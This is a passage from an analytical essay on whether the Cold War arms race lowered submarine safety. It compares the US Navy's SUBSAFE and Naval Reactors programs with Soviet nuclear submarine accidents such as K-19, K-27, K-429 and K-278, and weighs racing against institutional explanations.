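| Date | What the Navy added | State of the race |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Depth limits, certification criterion, audits | Each side completes about eight nuclear boats a year on average in the 1960s |
| 1969 | Periodic inspection cards | Each navy has some 90 nuclear boats by about 1970 |
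| 1974 | A single manual of requirements | Soviet yards complete about three boats for every American one in the 1970s |
| 1985 | Independent safety and quality assurance office | Soviet boats of the mid-1980s roughly match older American ones in quietness |
| 1986 | Regular audits of facilities and headquarters | As in 1985 |

The Navy changed the first criterion 37 times in eleven years before turning it into the manual of 1974. Sullivan says the Navy set up its audit system in 1963 and quotes an admiral who told Congress that the audits would check quality assurance in the shipyards. According to Leveson, however, the Navy audited only individual ships until 1986, when it began functional audits, which examine how an organization works. Since then, auditors have visited every level of the program, including the senior managers in Washington, every two years.

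SUBSAFE lacked its separate safety office for its first two decades, so the Navy did not produce the whole safeguard in 54 days. It added that office only after a review of whether discipline had slipped. But the timing also strengthens the case, because the Navy was still adding controls in 1985 and 1986, when its lead in quietness was shrinking and the Soviet Union had many more submarines. An anxious competitor that had tightened its rules after a disaster might be expected to let them loosen as the memory faded and its rival caught up. On paper, at least, American standards rose during the race in the 1960s and again near its end.

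### Safety as military strength

A defender of this view could also argue that the Navy raised its standards partly because safe submarines made it a stronger competitor. The best-known admirers of SUBSAFE do not make that argument. Sullivan's testimony never mentions the Soviet fleet. Leveson praises the program at length, but her account of Scorpion mentions the Cold War only as a reason for cutting corners. NASA's interest was in spaceflight. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* calls SUBSAFE "wildly successful" and offers it as an example for another industry. Scharre comes closest, because he mentions the program in an essay about arms races, but he uses it to qualify a point about how many accidents militaries expect.

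Sullivan does supply one of the argument's premises. He told Congress that sailors must be able to go to sea with full confidence in their submarine, and that only then can they concentrate on their mission. An attack submarine has more room to hide and maneuver in deep water, but a captain who doubts the pipes will stay shallow if he can. Thresher's class owed much of its value to a test depth almost twice that of its predecessors. The Navy could not use that depth while it was restricting its submarines to shallower water, and certification allowed it to do so again.

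Confidence gives a navy an advantage only when it rests on evidence, because a crew that trusts a bad joint will dive to the depth where it breaks. Thresher's builders were confident after about 40 dives to test depth, but the submarine was still lost.

The other premise is that losing a submarine weakens a navy. The loss of the hull itself mattered less than it might seem, because American yards completed a nuclear submarine about every seven weeks in the 1960s and could soon replace it. Replacing a trained crew and a shipyard team took longer. The larger loss was in what the remaining submarines could do, since after one accident every submarine in the Navy had to stay shallower. A commander who skips an inspection therefore risks part of the whole fleet's usefulness as well as his own ship.

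SUBSAFE could also increase the time submarines spent at sea. According to Leveson, the Navy first devised its periodic inspection cards to keep USS Queenfish in operation for an extra year in 1969. If inspectors could show that the critical parts were still sound, the submarine could stay out of the shipyard longer.

In January 2005 USS San Francisco ran head-on into an underwater mountain. The collision killed one man, injured others and badly damaged the bow, but the pressure hull held, the emergency blow worked and the ship returned to port under its own power. People in the SUBSAFE program credit it with the ship's survival. They cannot show that an uncertified boat of the same design would have sunk, but a navy at war would want a submarine that can survive such damage.

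All this bears on the reasoning behind the race to the bottom. Suppose that skipping a check saves time worth *g* to a navy, adds a probability *p* of losing a submarine, and that the loss would cost *L*. Skipping pays if

*g* > *p* × *L*.

A rival makes time more valuable and so raises *g*, as the usual argument holds, but it also raises *L*, because a submarine, its crew and the fleet's freedom to dive deep are all worth more when there is an enemy to hunt. If a rivalry doubles both, the choice is the same as in peacetime. Racing favors haste only if it raises the value of time proportionally more than the loss from an accident.

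Racing may often lower safety standards. The lives of the crew are part of *L* and are worth the same with or without a rival, so *L* as a whole probably grows more slowly than its military part. A lead of a few months can also matter enormously at certain moments, such as when one side is about to field a weapon the other cannot yet counter. The argument from military strength therefore removes the presumption that a rival must push a rational navy toward lower standards, but it does not show that racing is harmless.

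This argument cannot easily explain why the Navy waited. Before 1963, the Navy already had all these reasons for wanting sound pipes, and much of the evidence of a problem, since joints had failed on Barbel and other submarines. Portsmouth still stopped testing. In terms of the inequality, decision-makers thought that *p* was close to zero, so no loss from an accident, however large, would have persuaded them to delay the ship.

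## The case that racing lowers safety, from the Soviet record

The US Navy was ahead when it tightened its safety rules in 1963. The Soviet navy spent most of the Cold War trying to catch up, and a competitor that is behind has the most to gain from haste and more reason to gamble on unproven designs. If a new reactor fails, a trailing navy is still second, and if the reactor works, the navy may take the lead in some area.

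On this view, the Soviet government ordered submarines faster than its engineers could test them, kept working on a kind of reactor that the US Navy had tried and given up, and sent crews to sea in boats that their own captains thought unfit. *Innovation and safety in high-risk organizations*, an article on Oxford University Press's blog, contrasts a US Navy that became very cautious after Thresher with a Soviet navy that, aware of its inferior position, concentrated on pushing the limits of what its submarines could do. This version of the argument is that racing lowers standards only in the navy that is behind, so the US Navy's SUBSAFE program is not a counterexample.

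Unreliable boats were also a military disadvantage. Polmar lists doubts about the early nuclear submarines as one reason the Soviets developed an advanced diesel class alongside each nuclear one. The same doubts may explain why Moscow sent diesel boats to the Caribbean during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, according to The National Interest's *Russia's First Nuclear Attack Submarine Was a Real Killer* (2017). Diesel boats had to surface every few days, and American ships cornered them and chased them away.

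### K-19 goes to sea without backup cooling

In the late 1950s the Soviet Union had few weapons that could reach the United States, and the US Navy was about to send out submarines armed with Polaris missiles. The Soviet Union responded with the Hotel class of submarines, the first of which was K-19. According to *The Widowmaker*, a declassified US National Security Agency history from Cryptologic Almanac, the yard laid down the hull on 17 October 1958 and launched it less than six months later.

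K-19's trials went badly. A control rod bent and engineers had to dismantle and repair it, then the boat took on water and the rubber coating came off its hull, according to War History Online's *The Soviet ‘Hiroshima’ Submarine That Inspired Harrison Ford’s ‘K-19’*. In February 1961 the cooling circuit of one reactor lost pressure and nobody could explain why. The captain, Nikolai Zateyev, called the boat unfit for service and blamed the rush to catch up with the Americans, as We Are The Mighty's *This cursed Soviet submarine nearly caused a nuclear disaster* reports. The navy accepted it anyway and sent it on a large exercise in June.

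A clearer warning had come on 13 October 1960, when K-8, a November-class boat with the same type of reactor, lost cooling water through a rupture in its steam plant. The crew improvised an emergency cooling system and narrowly prevented a meltdown, but radioactive gas spread through the whole boat. K-19 still had no backup cooling when it sailed eight months later.

In both boats' reactors, pumps pushed high-pressure water past the fuel to carry heat away. Shutting down such a reactor stops the chain reaction, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying and giving off heat. A 70-megawatt reactor like K-19's still produces about 4 megawatts in the first moments after shutdown. If the water is gone, the fuel heats up until it melts.

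On 4 July 1961, in the North Atlantic, a pipe burst in the cooling system of one of K-19's reactors. The designers had put it where nobody could reach it. There was no backup cooling system, so eight men in light suits and masks went into the reactor compartment and welded together a makeshift one. It worked, but all eight died of radiation within days. Another submarine evacuated the crew. 19FortyFive reports 14 more radiation deaths over the next two years, while the *Almanac* lists only the eight deaths and about two dozen injuries. The navy cut out the reactor compartment, dumped it in the Kara Sea and had K-19 back in service by 1964.

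It is unclear how much of this was due to haste. The National Interest's *Russia's K-19* states that the boat lacked a backup because the yard had launched it so quickly. AwesomeStories, which gets the type of reactor wrong, blames a welder who ignored safety procedures when he installed the cooling pipes, and the *Almanac* calls the inaccessible pipe an engineering oversight. All of these can be true. A bad weld could have started the leak, and the missing backup then made it lethal. Hurried work makes both more likely, but none of these accounts cites a design record showing that somebody left out the backup to save time. The main witness for haste is Zateyev, who knew the boat better than anyone but had reason to blame its builders.

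The sequence of events is stronger evidence. The navy had nearly lost a reactor of this type to a coolant leak, and it sent out the next boat without fixing the weakness. A navy with no rival might have made the same mistake, but it could more easily have kept K-19 in port for a few months.

### K-27 and the reactor the Americans gave up

The United States and the Soviet Union both tried to cool submarine reactors with molten metal. It carries heat well and does not boil at the temperatures a reactor reaches, so the plant does not need high pressure and can be small for its power. The Americans chose sodium, which reacts violently with water, and tried it at sea in USS Seawolf. After several sodium-water reactions, the US Navy replaced the reactor with a water-cooled one. According to *VT-1 Atomic Reactor, Submarine*, the United States ended all of this work in 1957.

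The Soviet Union continued, using a mixture of lead and bismuth as the coolant. The mixture hardly reacts with air or water, but it has other drawbacks. It solidifies at about 123 °C. Neutrons turn some of the bismuth into polonium, which is dangerous to anyone who breathes it in. If oxygen gets into the circuit, the metal forms solid oxides that can clog the narrow channels around the fuel.

K-27's builders laid its keel in June 1958, six months before the land-based prototype of its reactor first ran at Obninsk, near Moscow. Toshinsky (2018), a scientist at the institute that developed the reactor, wrote in *The First in the World Reactor with Lead-Bismuth Coolant (Facility 27/VT)* that fixed deadlines imposed from above left practically no opportunity for the research the technology needed, and that this caused a number of failures.

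He gives an example from the prototype. Its builders worked quickly and wrapped the pipes in ordinary power-station insulation, which contained chlorides that are harmless when dry. Some small steam pipes leaked because nobody had thought it necessary to X-ray their welds, and the dripping water carried the chlorides onto the stainless steel coolant pipes, which cracked. Repairs took about a year.

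The lead-bismuth coolant also puzzled the scientists. In some tests at about 600 °C, thin steel tubes dissolved completely, while in others they lasted 2,000 hours undamaged. The results made sense only after two or three years of meetings, when two of Toshinsky's colleagues built a sensor for dissolved oxygen. By Toshinsky's account, people grasped how serious the coolant problem was only after the accident on K-27.

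K-27 entered service in October 1963 and made two long voyages without disaster. By 1967 its port steam generators, in which the hot metal coolant boils water for the turbines, were leaking. Water got into the coolant and oxides formed. The Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority (2015), which studied the wreck, reports that someone had noted before the boat's last cruise that the coolant needed cleaning, but nobody cleaned it. According to The National Interest, the crew also warned that the reactor had malfunctioned similarly in 1967 and that no test had yet shown that it worked properly. The navy still ordered K-27 to take part in an exercise (Johnston, *K-27 submarine reactor accident, 1968*).

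On 24 May 1968 the boat was running submerged at maximum power in the Barents Sea. A survivor recalled in BBC's *Eyewitness* that this was a short trip to check that everything worked before a 70-day voyage, and that the crew had hardly slept for three days. As they raised the power from 83 percent, an automatic control rod moved out of the port reactor for two or three seconds. Between 60 and 90 seconds later, the reactor's power fell to 7 percent. Oxides and other deposits had blocked the liquid-metal coolant, and the heat had wrecked about a fifth of the fuel. The temperature sensor that should have triggered an emergency shutdown was in another part of the core, where the coolant was still flowing.

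Twelve men received more than 600 roentgens, a dose that kills most people who go untreated. The Norwegian authority reports five early deaths, one of them from suffocation in a gas mask, and notes a later estimate of nine. The survivor quoted by the BBC also said nine men died, and he thought competition with the West was the cause. He quoted Khrushchev's promise to catch up and overtake, and said, "They kept churning out new subs, regardless of the risk to people."

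K-27 is the best-documented case of haste in the Soviet record, because Toshinsky, who worked on the technology, describes how deadlines displaced research. His testimony is biased, since he still promotes lead-bismuth reactors for civilian use and blaming the timetable protects their reputation. The survivor remembered K-27 as slower to build than other Soviet nuclear submarines, and so expensive that its sailors called it the Little Golden Fish. Both accounts can be right, since a yard can spend five years building a submarine around a reactor that scientists have not had time to understand. The decision to sail with dirty coolant, however, came from an exercise schedule, and no source connects it to anything the US Navy was doing that spring.

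### What the Alfa class bought with its reactor

The Soviet navy kept using lead-bismuth reactors after the accident and put them into all seven boats of the Alfa class, which it built for speed.

The idea was an underwater interceptor, a submarine that could reach a reported target before the report went out of date. Rawool-Sullivan, Moskowitz and Shelenkova (2002), in *Technical and Proliferation-Related Aspects of the Dismantlement of Russian Alfa-Class Nuclear Submarines*, give the first specification as 1,500 tons and about 40 knots. The power needed to push a submerged hull through water rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so taking a given hull from 30 knots to 41 requires about

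(41/30)³ ≈ 2.6

times the power. The designers therefore wanted a very small hull and a very powerful reactor. They chose titanium for the hull because it is lighter than steel, and they automated the machinery so heavily that the first version needed a crew of only 15 to 17. The final design grew to 2,300 tons. Alfas were noisy, but their designers expected them to outrun any torpedo.

A water-cooled submarine can shut down its reactor in harbor and let most of its crew rest, but an Alfa had to keep its metal coolant hot. If the coolant fell below 123 °C, it solidified around the fuel and the submarine was useless. The navy built a plant at the Alfas' base, Zapadnaya Litsa, to supply them with superheated steam, and moored a ship and a floating barracks nearby to supply more from their own boilers. This arrangement was unreliable and broke down in the 1980s. After that, crews kept the reactors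 running around the clock, even in port, until the submarines were retired.

Nobody ever refueled an Alfa. Rawool-Sullivan and colleagues consider refueling technically impossible, because the metal coolant would have solidified while workers were removing the fuel. Toshinsky replies in effect that engineers had developed and tested a safe way to thaw a frozen reactor, and that the navy retired the boats before using it.

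He is more critical of how the steam generators were handled. Engineers had tested a scale model and found no wear, but when they ran a full-size unit on land, vibration ground the tubes against their supports until they leaked. By then seven Alfas with the same steam generators were close to completion in two yards. The obvious course was to stop work and replace them, but "nobody had the courage" to propose this to the people in charge. The change came only after the first boat had been to sea and had problems of its own. That boat also had the cracking that chlorides had caused on the prototype. Its reactor compartment was already in place when the problem was found, so the yard left it alone and the navy retired the boat early. Builders of the civilian icebreaker Lenin had found similar insulation and accepted a short delay to replace it. Their choice was easier because the reactor plant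 was still being installed, but it is the closest example in the record of the same decision without a military deadline.

The Alfa is a weaker example of recklessness than its reputation suggests. Its designers had reasons to think a lead-bismuth reactor was safer than a water-cooled one. The coolant boils at about 1,670 °C, so overheating cannot burst the circuit, and a leak seals itself as the metal hardens. No Alfa appears in the list of fatal Soviet submarine accidents in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Families of Russian Sub Casualties Need Help*. The main drawback of the fast design was poor reliability. The equipment was unique and hard to maintain, and Oxford University Press's article reports that by 1990 the navy had retired every Alfa except one, which had received a different reactor. Rawool-Sullivan and colleagues attribute the end of the design to accidents, maintenance and safety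 worries, and progress in ordinary water-cooled reactors.

### K-429 sails with a borrowed crew

In June 1983, K-429, a Charlie-class cruise missile submarine, was back in the Pacific after a long voyage. It badly needed repairs, its crew was on leave, and its captain, Nikolay Suvorov, was waiting for a transfer. It still had nuclear weapons aboard, so on paper it was ready for service.

Fleet headquarters then ordered Suvorov to take K-429 out for an exercise. He objected that the exercise was due in the autumn and that he knew the submarine was out of order because he had brought it in himself. His superiors asked whether he would prefer a court-martial or expulsion from the Communist Party. Tereshkin (2000), who interviewed him, writes that Suvorov gave in.

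Headquarters put together a crew from five different boats. Soviet rules classed a submarine as unready if 30 percent of its men were substitutes. K-429 sailed with 120 people instead of the regulation 87, and Suvorov did not know many of them. His next order was to go straight to a firing range where the water was about 2,000 meters deep. He refused this one because he wanted to do a test dive first. He chose to dive in Sarannaya Bay, which is about 50 meters deep in Tereshkin's account and 33 in National Security Journal's *A Russian Nuclear Submarine Did the Unthinkable*.

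As K-429 dived, water poured through an open ventilation duct into the reactor compartment. The 14 men there shut down the reactor and reported the flooding before they died. The submarine took on 420 cubic meters of water and settled on the bottom. Somebody had welded its emergency buoys to the hull to keep them from coming off at sea, and had welded down the escape capsule too. Suvorov expected the duty officer ashore to notice that he had not reported surfacing, but nobody did. The next day two volunteers left through the torpedo tubes and swam to land. The fleet learned that it had lost a submarine only after border guards stopped them. Rescuers brought most of the others out through the torpedo tubes too. Sixteen men died, and a court sent Suvorov to prison for ten years.

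The U.S. Naval Institute's list instead reports five deaths in June and 16 more when the boat sank again at its pier that September. Tereshkin's account is the better evidence for the first sinking, because he spoke to the captain and quotes Admiral Yevgeny Chernov. Chernov read the investigation file as a member of an expert committee and concluded that Suvorov's superiors had forced him to sea in a defective boat. The National Interest's *A Russian Nuclear Submarine 'Became Instantly Flooded' and Sank* also reports 14 deaths in the flooding that June.

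Of the three accidents, this one is the clearest case of a commander overruling a safety objection, but it has the weakest connection to the arms race. Tereshkin mentions no American deployment that made the exercise urgent and no new weapon that needed a trial. Navies do hold exercises because they have rivals, but by that standard almost every order in a peacetime navy would be an effect of racing. Racing would then explain good seamanship as well as bad, including Suvorov's test dive, which took a few hours and probably saved more than a hundred men, since nobody could have escaped from 2,000 meters.

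### The wider accident record

These are the other serious accidents on Soviet nuclear submarines up to 1991, mainly from the U.S. Naval Institute's list, with the cause where an account gives one:

| Date | Boat | What happened | Deaths | Boat lost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 1960 | K-8 | Coolant leak after a rupture in the steam plant | None at the time | No |
| Feb 1965 | K-11 | Two reactor accidents during refueling | None | No; new reactors |
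| Sept 1967 | K-3 | Hydraulic fire in torpedo compartment | 39 | No |
| Apr 1970 | K-8 | Fire after short circuits; sank in heavy seas | 35 to 58 | Yes |
| Feb 1972 | K-19 | Hydraulic fire | 28 | No |
| June 1973 | K-56 | Collision with a Soviet research ship | 28 | No |
| Sept 1976 | K-47 | Fire | 8 | No |
| Oct 1976 | K-171 | Fire in missile compartment | 3 | No |
| Aug 1980 | An Echo I boat | Fire; men suffocated in the extinguishing gas | 9 | No |
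| June 1984 | K-131 | Fire | 13 | No |
| Aug 1985 | K-431 | Explosion during refueling | 10 | Wrecked in port |
| Oct 1986 | K-219 | Seawater reached missile fuel; explosion | 4 | Yes |
| Apr 1989 | K-278 | Fire fed by a burst air line | 42 | Yes |
| June 1989 | K-192 | Reactor coolant leak | Unknown | No |

No official total exists to check this against. Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, asked the Russian defense minister to declassify the accidents. The head of the navy replied in November 2002 and acknowledged only K-19's, according to Bellona (2003). Others who have counted the accidents have each used their own criteria.

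Oxford University Press's article reports "at least 15 major accidents" after 1963, counting those that destroyed a submarine or badly damaged its reactor. This excludes K-19's reactor accident, which happened before that period, and fires such as K-3's, which killed 39 men but did not destroy the submarine or badly damage its reactor. Counts of reactor accidents alone are smaller. The National Interest's *Chernobyl At Sea* (2019) lists ten submarines that had nuclear accidents, plus K-11. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear-Powered Ships* lists five accidents that left a reactor beyond repair.

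The specialist literature is more cautious. Reistad and Ølgaard (2006), in *Inventory and Source Term Evaluation of Russian Nuclear Power Plants*, distinguish between runaway chain reactions, losses of cooling and sinkings, which release different amounts of radioactivity. An earlier survey from NKS (1996), the Nordic body for nuclear safety research, includes a warning that some of its assessments might be incorrect. It lists a possible American reactor accident in 1954 with a question mark.

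Death tolls vary even more, because some include diesel submarines. The U.S. Naval Institute's article gives 758 dead in fifty years, although the entries in its list through 1989 add up to about 715. About 455 of those deaths happened on or beside diesel boats. An explosion on one of them, B-37, killed 132 people in harbor in January 1962, many of them ashore or on neighboring boats. The other 260 or so deaths were on nuclear submarines. *Nuclear Submarine Accidents* (2012) gives at least 507 deaths since 1961, so its total must include diesel boats, accidents after 1991, or both.

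By the end of the Cold War, accidents had permanently sunk three Soviet nuclear submarines and two American ones. Polmar's table for early 1981 shows one Soviet loss and two American, so a Western reader who judged by sinkings at that date would have thought the US Navy more careless. The Soviet reactor accidents and most of the fires were still secret. Three more Soviet boats sank in the 1980s, including K-429, which the Soviet navy raised. Those sinkings and the disclosures that followed changed the comparison.

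### How much of it the race explains

Many of the accidents in the table have documented causes other than deadlines or the rivalry. Refueling accidents are the clearest example. To refuel a reactor, workers lift its lid, and if control rods come up with it, a chain reaction can start. According to Wikipedia's *Soviet submarine K-11*, the people lifting K-11's lid did not follow their instructions, and somebody decided to continue the job after the first accident. Twenty years later, a crane at Chazhma Bay raised K-431's lid too high, causing an explosion that threw off the twelve-ton lid and killed ten men on the spot. Neither account mentions pressure to finish early.

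A sailor smoking in the torpedo compartment may have started the fire on K-3. On K-8 in 1970, fire killed 13 men by the Naval Institute's count, and the captain had already moved others to a passing ship when Moscow ordered him to send them back. The submarine sank under tow, with 22 more dead. K-8 was returning from a huge exercise, but the fatal order was meant to save the damaged boat. On K-219, a missile-fuel leak and fire killed a man in 1973, and the navy sealed that silo and returned the submarine to duty. *In 1986 a Russian Submarine with 27 Nuclear Missiles Sank And Exploded* (Peck, 2019) describes how seawater later mixed with the fuel in another silo, producing heat and toxic gas, and the silo exploded although a crewman had vented it. The explosion looks like the result of poor maintenance or of a missile too dangerous to carry, and the Soviet Union had chosen to carry that missile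 on patrol off the American coast.

K-278, the deep-diving boat that NATO called Mike, is a less clear case. It was a prototype, yet the navy sent it on operational patrols. Montgomery, in *The Komsomolets Disaster*, puts its working depth at more than 3,000 feet, far beyond any American submarine's. On 7 April 1989 it was cruising at only 1,250 feet when a high-pressure air line burst in the rearmost compartment. Oil sprayed onto a hot surface and caught fire, and air from the broken line fed the flames. The captain surfaced the boat, which stayed afloat for more than five hours. Most of the 42 men who died had ended up in near-freezing water before the first ship arrived.

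The depth record therefore had little to do with how the fire began. But Tereshkin accuses the navy of sending out a defective boat with an untrained crew, and Bystrov discusses weaknesses in design, construction and management in *The Loss of the Soviet Submarine 'Komsomolets'*, an article for the Soviet military's newspaper. Rushing an experimental submarine into service before its crew can handle an emergency is the kind of haste the argument predicts. In this case, though, the evidence for the rush is an accusation, with no timetable to support it.

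A defender of the argument could reply that competition may also have caused the maintenance failures, by making the Soviet Union build more submarines than it could maintain. Polmar reports that Soviet yards launched 17 or 18 nuclear submarines in 1970, while American yards launched three. Skilled welders and dock space used for new submarines were not available for repairing old ones. This explanation is probably true to some degree, but showing it would take repair records or budgets in which new construction displaced upkeep, and the accounts of the fires and refueling accidents contain no such evidence. A country can also neglect maintenance for reasons unrelated to a rival.

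The dates are also a problem for the argument. The best evidence of haste concerns decisions about K-19, K-27 and the Alfas from the mid-1950s to the 1970s, when the Soviet navy was building its first nuclear submarines and its reactor engineers faced fixed deadlines. If being behind made the navy careless, its safety record should have improved as it caught up. By the 1980s it had far more submarines than the US Navy and was closing the gap in quietness, yet it then lost K-429, K-219 and K-278 within six years.

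Part of the explanation may be that the early boats stayed in service for decades, so a hurried design could go on killing people long after the first rush. K-131, K-431 and K-192 belonged to the Echo II class, which dated from that rush and shared its reactor plant with the Novembers and Hotels. But the three boats that sank in the 1980s came from later classes that did not use the rushed first reactor, and the deaths aboard them resulted from an open duct, a leaking missile silo and a burst air line.

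## The case that institutions decided the outcome

Cold War rivalry put pressure on both navies, so it cannot by itself explain why one kept losing submarines after the other had stopped. A third view is that the difference came from how each navy ran its submarine program, especially who could refuse to accept a ship or to send one to sea. On this view, those arrangements determined how often each navy cut corners under that pressure.

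In 1983, K-429's captain told his superiors that his boat was unfit, and they threatened him with a court-martial. The Soviet navy was behind for most of the Cold War, so the two navies were not under equal pressure, but the American lead in quietness does not seem to explain that threat.

### Studies of the two navies

Paul Bierly and J.-C. Spender, management scholars who had both qualified as nuclear officers in the US Navy, published an article in 1995 on the culture of American nuclear submarines. According to Talking About Organizations' *Culture and High Reliability*, they drew on their own experience and treated the submarine force as a high-reliability organization, one that has far fewer serious accidents than its hazardous, complex technology would suggest. Managing the whole system in such an organization takes central knowledge, but a fault can spread so fast that someone on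 the spot has to act without asking. Bierly and Spender argued that culture and formal structure support each other. Roughly, headquarters can trust a crew to act alone if it has trained the crew to think as it does.

A study of one safe organization cannot show what made it safe. *Innovation and Learning in High-Reliability Organizations* (Bierly, Gallagher and Spender, 2008) therefore compares American and Soviet attack submarines from 1970 to 2000. The Americans kept one basic design and changed it a part at a time, for example by adding vertical missile tubes to the Los Angeles class. The Soviets built several different types to try out new ideas. A yard that changes one part of a familiar boat has a better idea where to look when something goes wrong, and what one crew learns applies to the rest of the class. The three scholars also note that gradual change can hinder radical innovation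 and make a fleet less flexible.

Thresher fits this well, because its designers changed the diving depth and the machinery mountings in a single class. The 1950s are a poor fit, because the US Navy was the one experimenting with one-off boats then. The later American choice also owed something to the mission. According to the summary of this research on Oxford University Press's blog, the US Navy needed its submarines mostly for one job, and that makes it easier for a navy to keep to one design.

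The third study asks how each side made its decisions. Bierly, Gallagher and Spender (2014), in *Innovation decision making in high-risk organizations*, traced both programs from 1970 to 1996. They used actor-network theory, which follows how people with different aims come to share a definition of a problem and then bargain, or force one another, into a solution. James Madison University's *Dr. Gallagher Explains Implications of Innovation in Publication* lists the four propositions they arrived at:

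- Open communication among people who know the technology makes a program more reliable.
- Dividing power also makes it more reliable, because people then have to negotiate, which discourages radical designs.
- People who belong to several groups at once, such as an admiral who also deals with shipyards and Congress, tend to form the coalition that dominates decisions.
- Without strong advocates for safety, cost and performance win, especially in an organization whose technology is inferior to its competitors'.

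If the last proposition is right that a lagging navy finds performance goals harder to resist, then racing and institutions are compatible explanations. A race creates the pressure, and institutions affect how much of it reaches the people who inspect the pipes.

These propositions come from the same two histories that they explain, so they are hypotheses more than results. Starting in 1970 also makes the American record look better, because it leaves out the losses of Thresher and Scorpion. A study of the 1960s would have had to explain why the US Navy had lost two nuclear submarines and the Soviet navy none. Whatever made American submarines reliable after 1970 was either new or had not been enough to prevent those earlier losses.

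The claim about divided power is hard to reconcile with Rickover, who for decades controlled everything to do with American naval reactors. Polmar has argued almost the opposite, that American design suffered from Stalinist central control while Soviet bureaus competed openly. The naval historian Norman Friedman, in *A Further Comment on Cold War Submarines*, thinks Polmar is wrong about both countries. Rickover lost some important fights, failing to stop the machinery rafts that made the Thresher class quiet and failing to get the Navy to build a cruise-missile submarine. Friedman sees little competition on the Soviet side, because each bureau tended to specialize and a single organization developed the reactors.

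If Friedman is right, power in the American program was more divided than Rickover's reputation suggests, which supports the argument of Bierly and his colleagues. But the Soviets also had a single reactor organization, so having one cannot be what made American reactors safer. The difference must be in how far each organization could refuse demands from above. Toshinsky's engineers worked to deadlines set by their superiors, while Rickover largely set his own terms.

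### How Naval Reactors worked

Rickover set up Naval Reactors in 1948, ten years before the first Soviet nuclear submarine, and ran it for almost 34 years. Navies normally move officers on every few years, and the US Navy tried to retire him more than once. *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (Duncan, 1990), an official history prepared for the Department of Energy, describes how Congress stepped in each time. In 1953 the Senate held up the Navy's list of promotions to admiral because Rickover's name was not on it. After 1964 he needed reappointment every two years, and he kept getting it until he was nearly 82. Because he expected to stay, he had more reason to fix a doubtful pipe than an officer who would leave in three years and could pass the problem on to a successor.

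Hyman Rickover was both an admiral in the Navy and an official of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that developed reactors. The Navy ran the ships and the commission was responsible for nuclear research, so he needed authority in both to control a reactor from design to disposal. Holding both jobs also protected him, because a senior admiral who disliked his decisions had no authority over his civilian post. When Congress later abolished the commission, it required by law that the naval reactor program keep its civilian side.

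Rickover's control over personnel mattered at least as much. He interviewed every officer who applied for nuclear training, ran his own schools, and turned down many experienced submariners because he thought they would not adapt. The arms race made this policy harder to maintain. Vice Admiral William Smedberg, the Navy's chief of personnel, told the Thresher inquiry that yards were producing Polaris submarines faster than the Navy could find crews for them. Rickover still did not lower his standard, and the rest of the fleet suffered as a result. The officers he had accepted were overworked, and the shortage was so severe that the Navy had transferred Thresher's captain and second-in-command to other duties before its last voyage.

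Naval Reactors also supervised its contractors closely. Two laboratories, Bettis and Knolls, worked only for Naval Reactors, so its projects never had to wait behind other customers' work. Rickover's representatives in shipyards and factories wrote to him every week and became known as "Rickover's spies." Shipyards needed his office's approval to depart from a reactor specification. His staff also had enough technical knowledge to argue with contractors.

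Rickover told his engineers to leave schedule and budget out of their technical recommendations. He called those matters "political" and dealt with them himself. His third successor, Admiral Skip Bowman, described a similar practice to Congress in 2003, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia (*Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman*). He said the staff first work out which solutions are technically acceptable, and only then look for one that fits the budget and schedule. If none fits, they ask for more money or time.

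This resembles the separation of technical authority from program managers under SUBSAFE, but the two American programs differ in how they arrange it. SUBSAFE relies on an independent safety office. Bowman thinks a separate safety department trying to impose itself on everyone else is a mistake, and he keeps only a small group of safety analysts as a last check. Rickover believed that responsibility must rest with one identifiable person. The claim that institutions decided the outcome is therefore too broad to be much use to anyone designing one. Both programs have written records, outside audits, and someone who can refuse.

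Rickover was unsure whether his principles would outlast him, because so much depended on him. In 1982 President Reagan signed an executive order that kept the double appointment and gave the director a term of eight years, and Congress later put its provisions into law. In 2003 Bowman reported that nuclear-powered ships had steamed more than 128 million miles without a reactor accident. He was praising his own organization, but by then it had run for two decades without Rickover, which suggests that the safety record did not depend only on Rickover himself.

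Critics have accused Naval Reactors of achieving safety by refusing to innovate, and of failing to produce a small, light, cheap reactor. Duncan replies that the office examined gas-cooled, liquid-metal and organic designs, and that navies and power companies around the world also settled on pressurized water. Both could be right, since pressurized water may have been the best available choice even if a powerful office had stopped questioning it.

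### Two standards in one submarine

Thresher went to sea under two systems of management. Naval Reactors controlled the reactor and its pipes, and the Bureau of Ships controlled nearly everything else. The history thesis *Effects of the USS Thresher Disaster upon Submarine Safety and Deep-Submergence Capabilities* (Callaghan, 1987), based partly on interviews with officers of the time, describes them as competing for limited resources and working by different rules.

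The Court of Inquiry found that the nuclear part had higher standards of design and quality assurance, and stricter administrative control. Rickover kept X-rays of reactor welds for years, while X-rays from the non-nuclear parts of Thresher and its sister Tinosa had disappeared at Portsmouth. He already required the written procedures, audits and records that the Bureau adopted only after the sinking. In February 1962, fourteen months before the sinking, he wrote to the head of the Bureau that a submarine's seawater systems mattered as much to its safety as the nuclear ones.

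The contrast between the reactor and the seawater pipes is the best evidence for the institutional view, better than any comparison with the Soviet Union. The ship, yard, year and Soviet threat were the same for both, but only the reactor had an office that could insist on its standards. The US Navy also did not need a disaster to adopt strict rules, since Naval Reactors had them before there was a Soviet nuclear submarine to compete with.

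The reactor and the rest of the ship differed in other ways too. Several witnesses told the Court that the Navy had not applied nuclear standards elsewhere because of the expense. Rickover called that specious, on the grounds that doing a weld properly costs less than repairing it, but he had not had to find the money for the whole ship. A reactor also frightened people in a way that a seawater pipe did not. In the foreword to Duncan's book, an officer who had worked with Rickover writes that Rickover knew one small nuclear accident could end his career and set the whole program back. USNI News' *Newly Declassified Report Shows How Rickover Worked to Explain Radiation Risk* (2022) reports that after Thresher sank, he had to reassure Congress and the public that its reactor would neither explode nor contaminate the sea.

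A reactor accident could have ended the Navy's use of nuclear propulsion, so the loss *L* in the inequality *g* > *p* × *L* included the loss of nuclear propulsion. This gave Rickover a reason for caution that the manager of an overhaul running behind schedule did not have.

The two systems also coexisted for about fifteen years without the stricter one spreading. Callaghan suggests that competition between them may have contributed to the sinking of Thresher by dividing the Navy's attention. The Navy extended Rickover's methods to the seawater pipes only after Thresher was lost, so a good institution in one part of a navy does not necessarily protect the rest.

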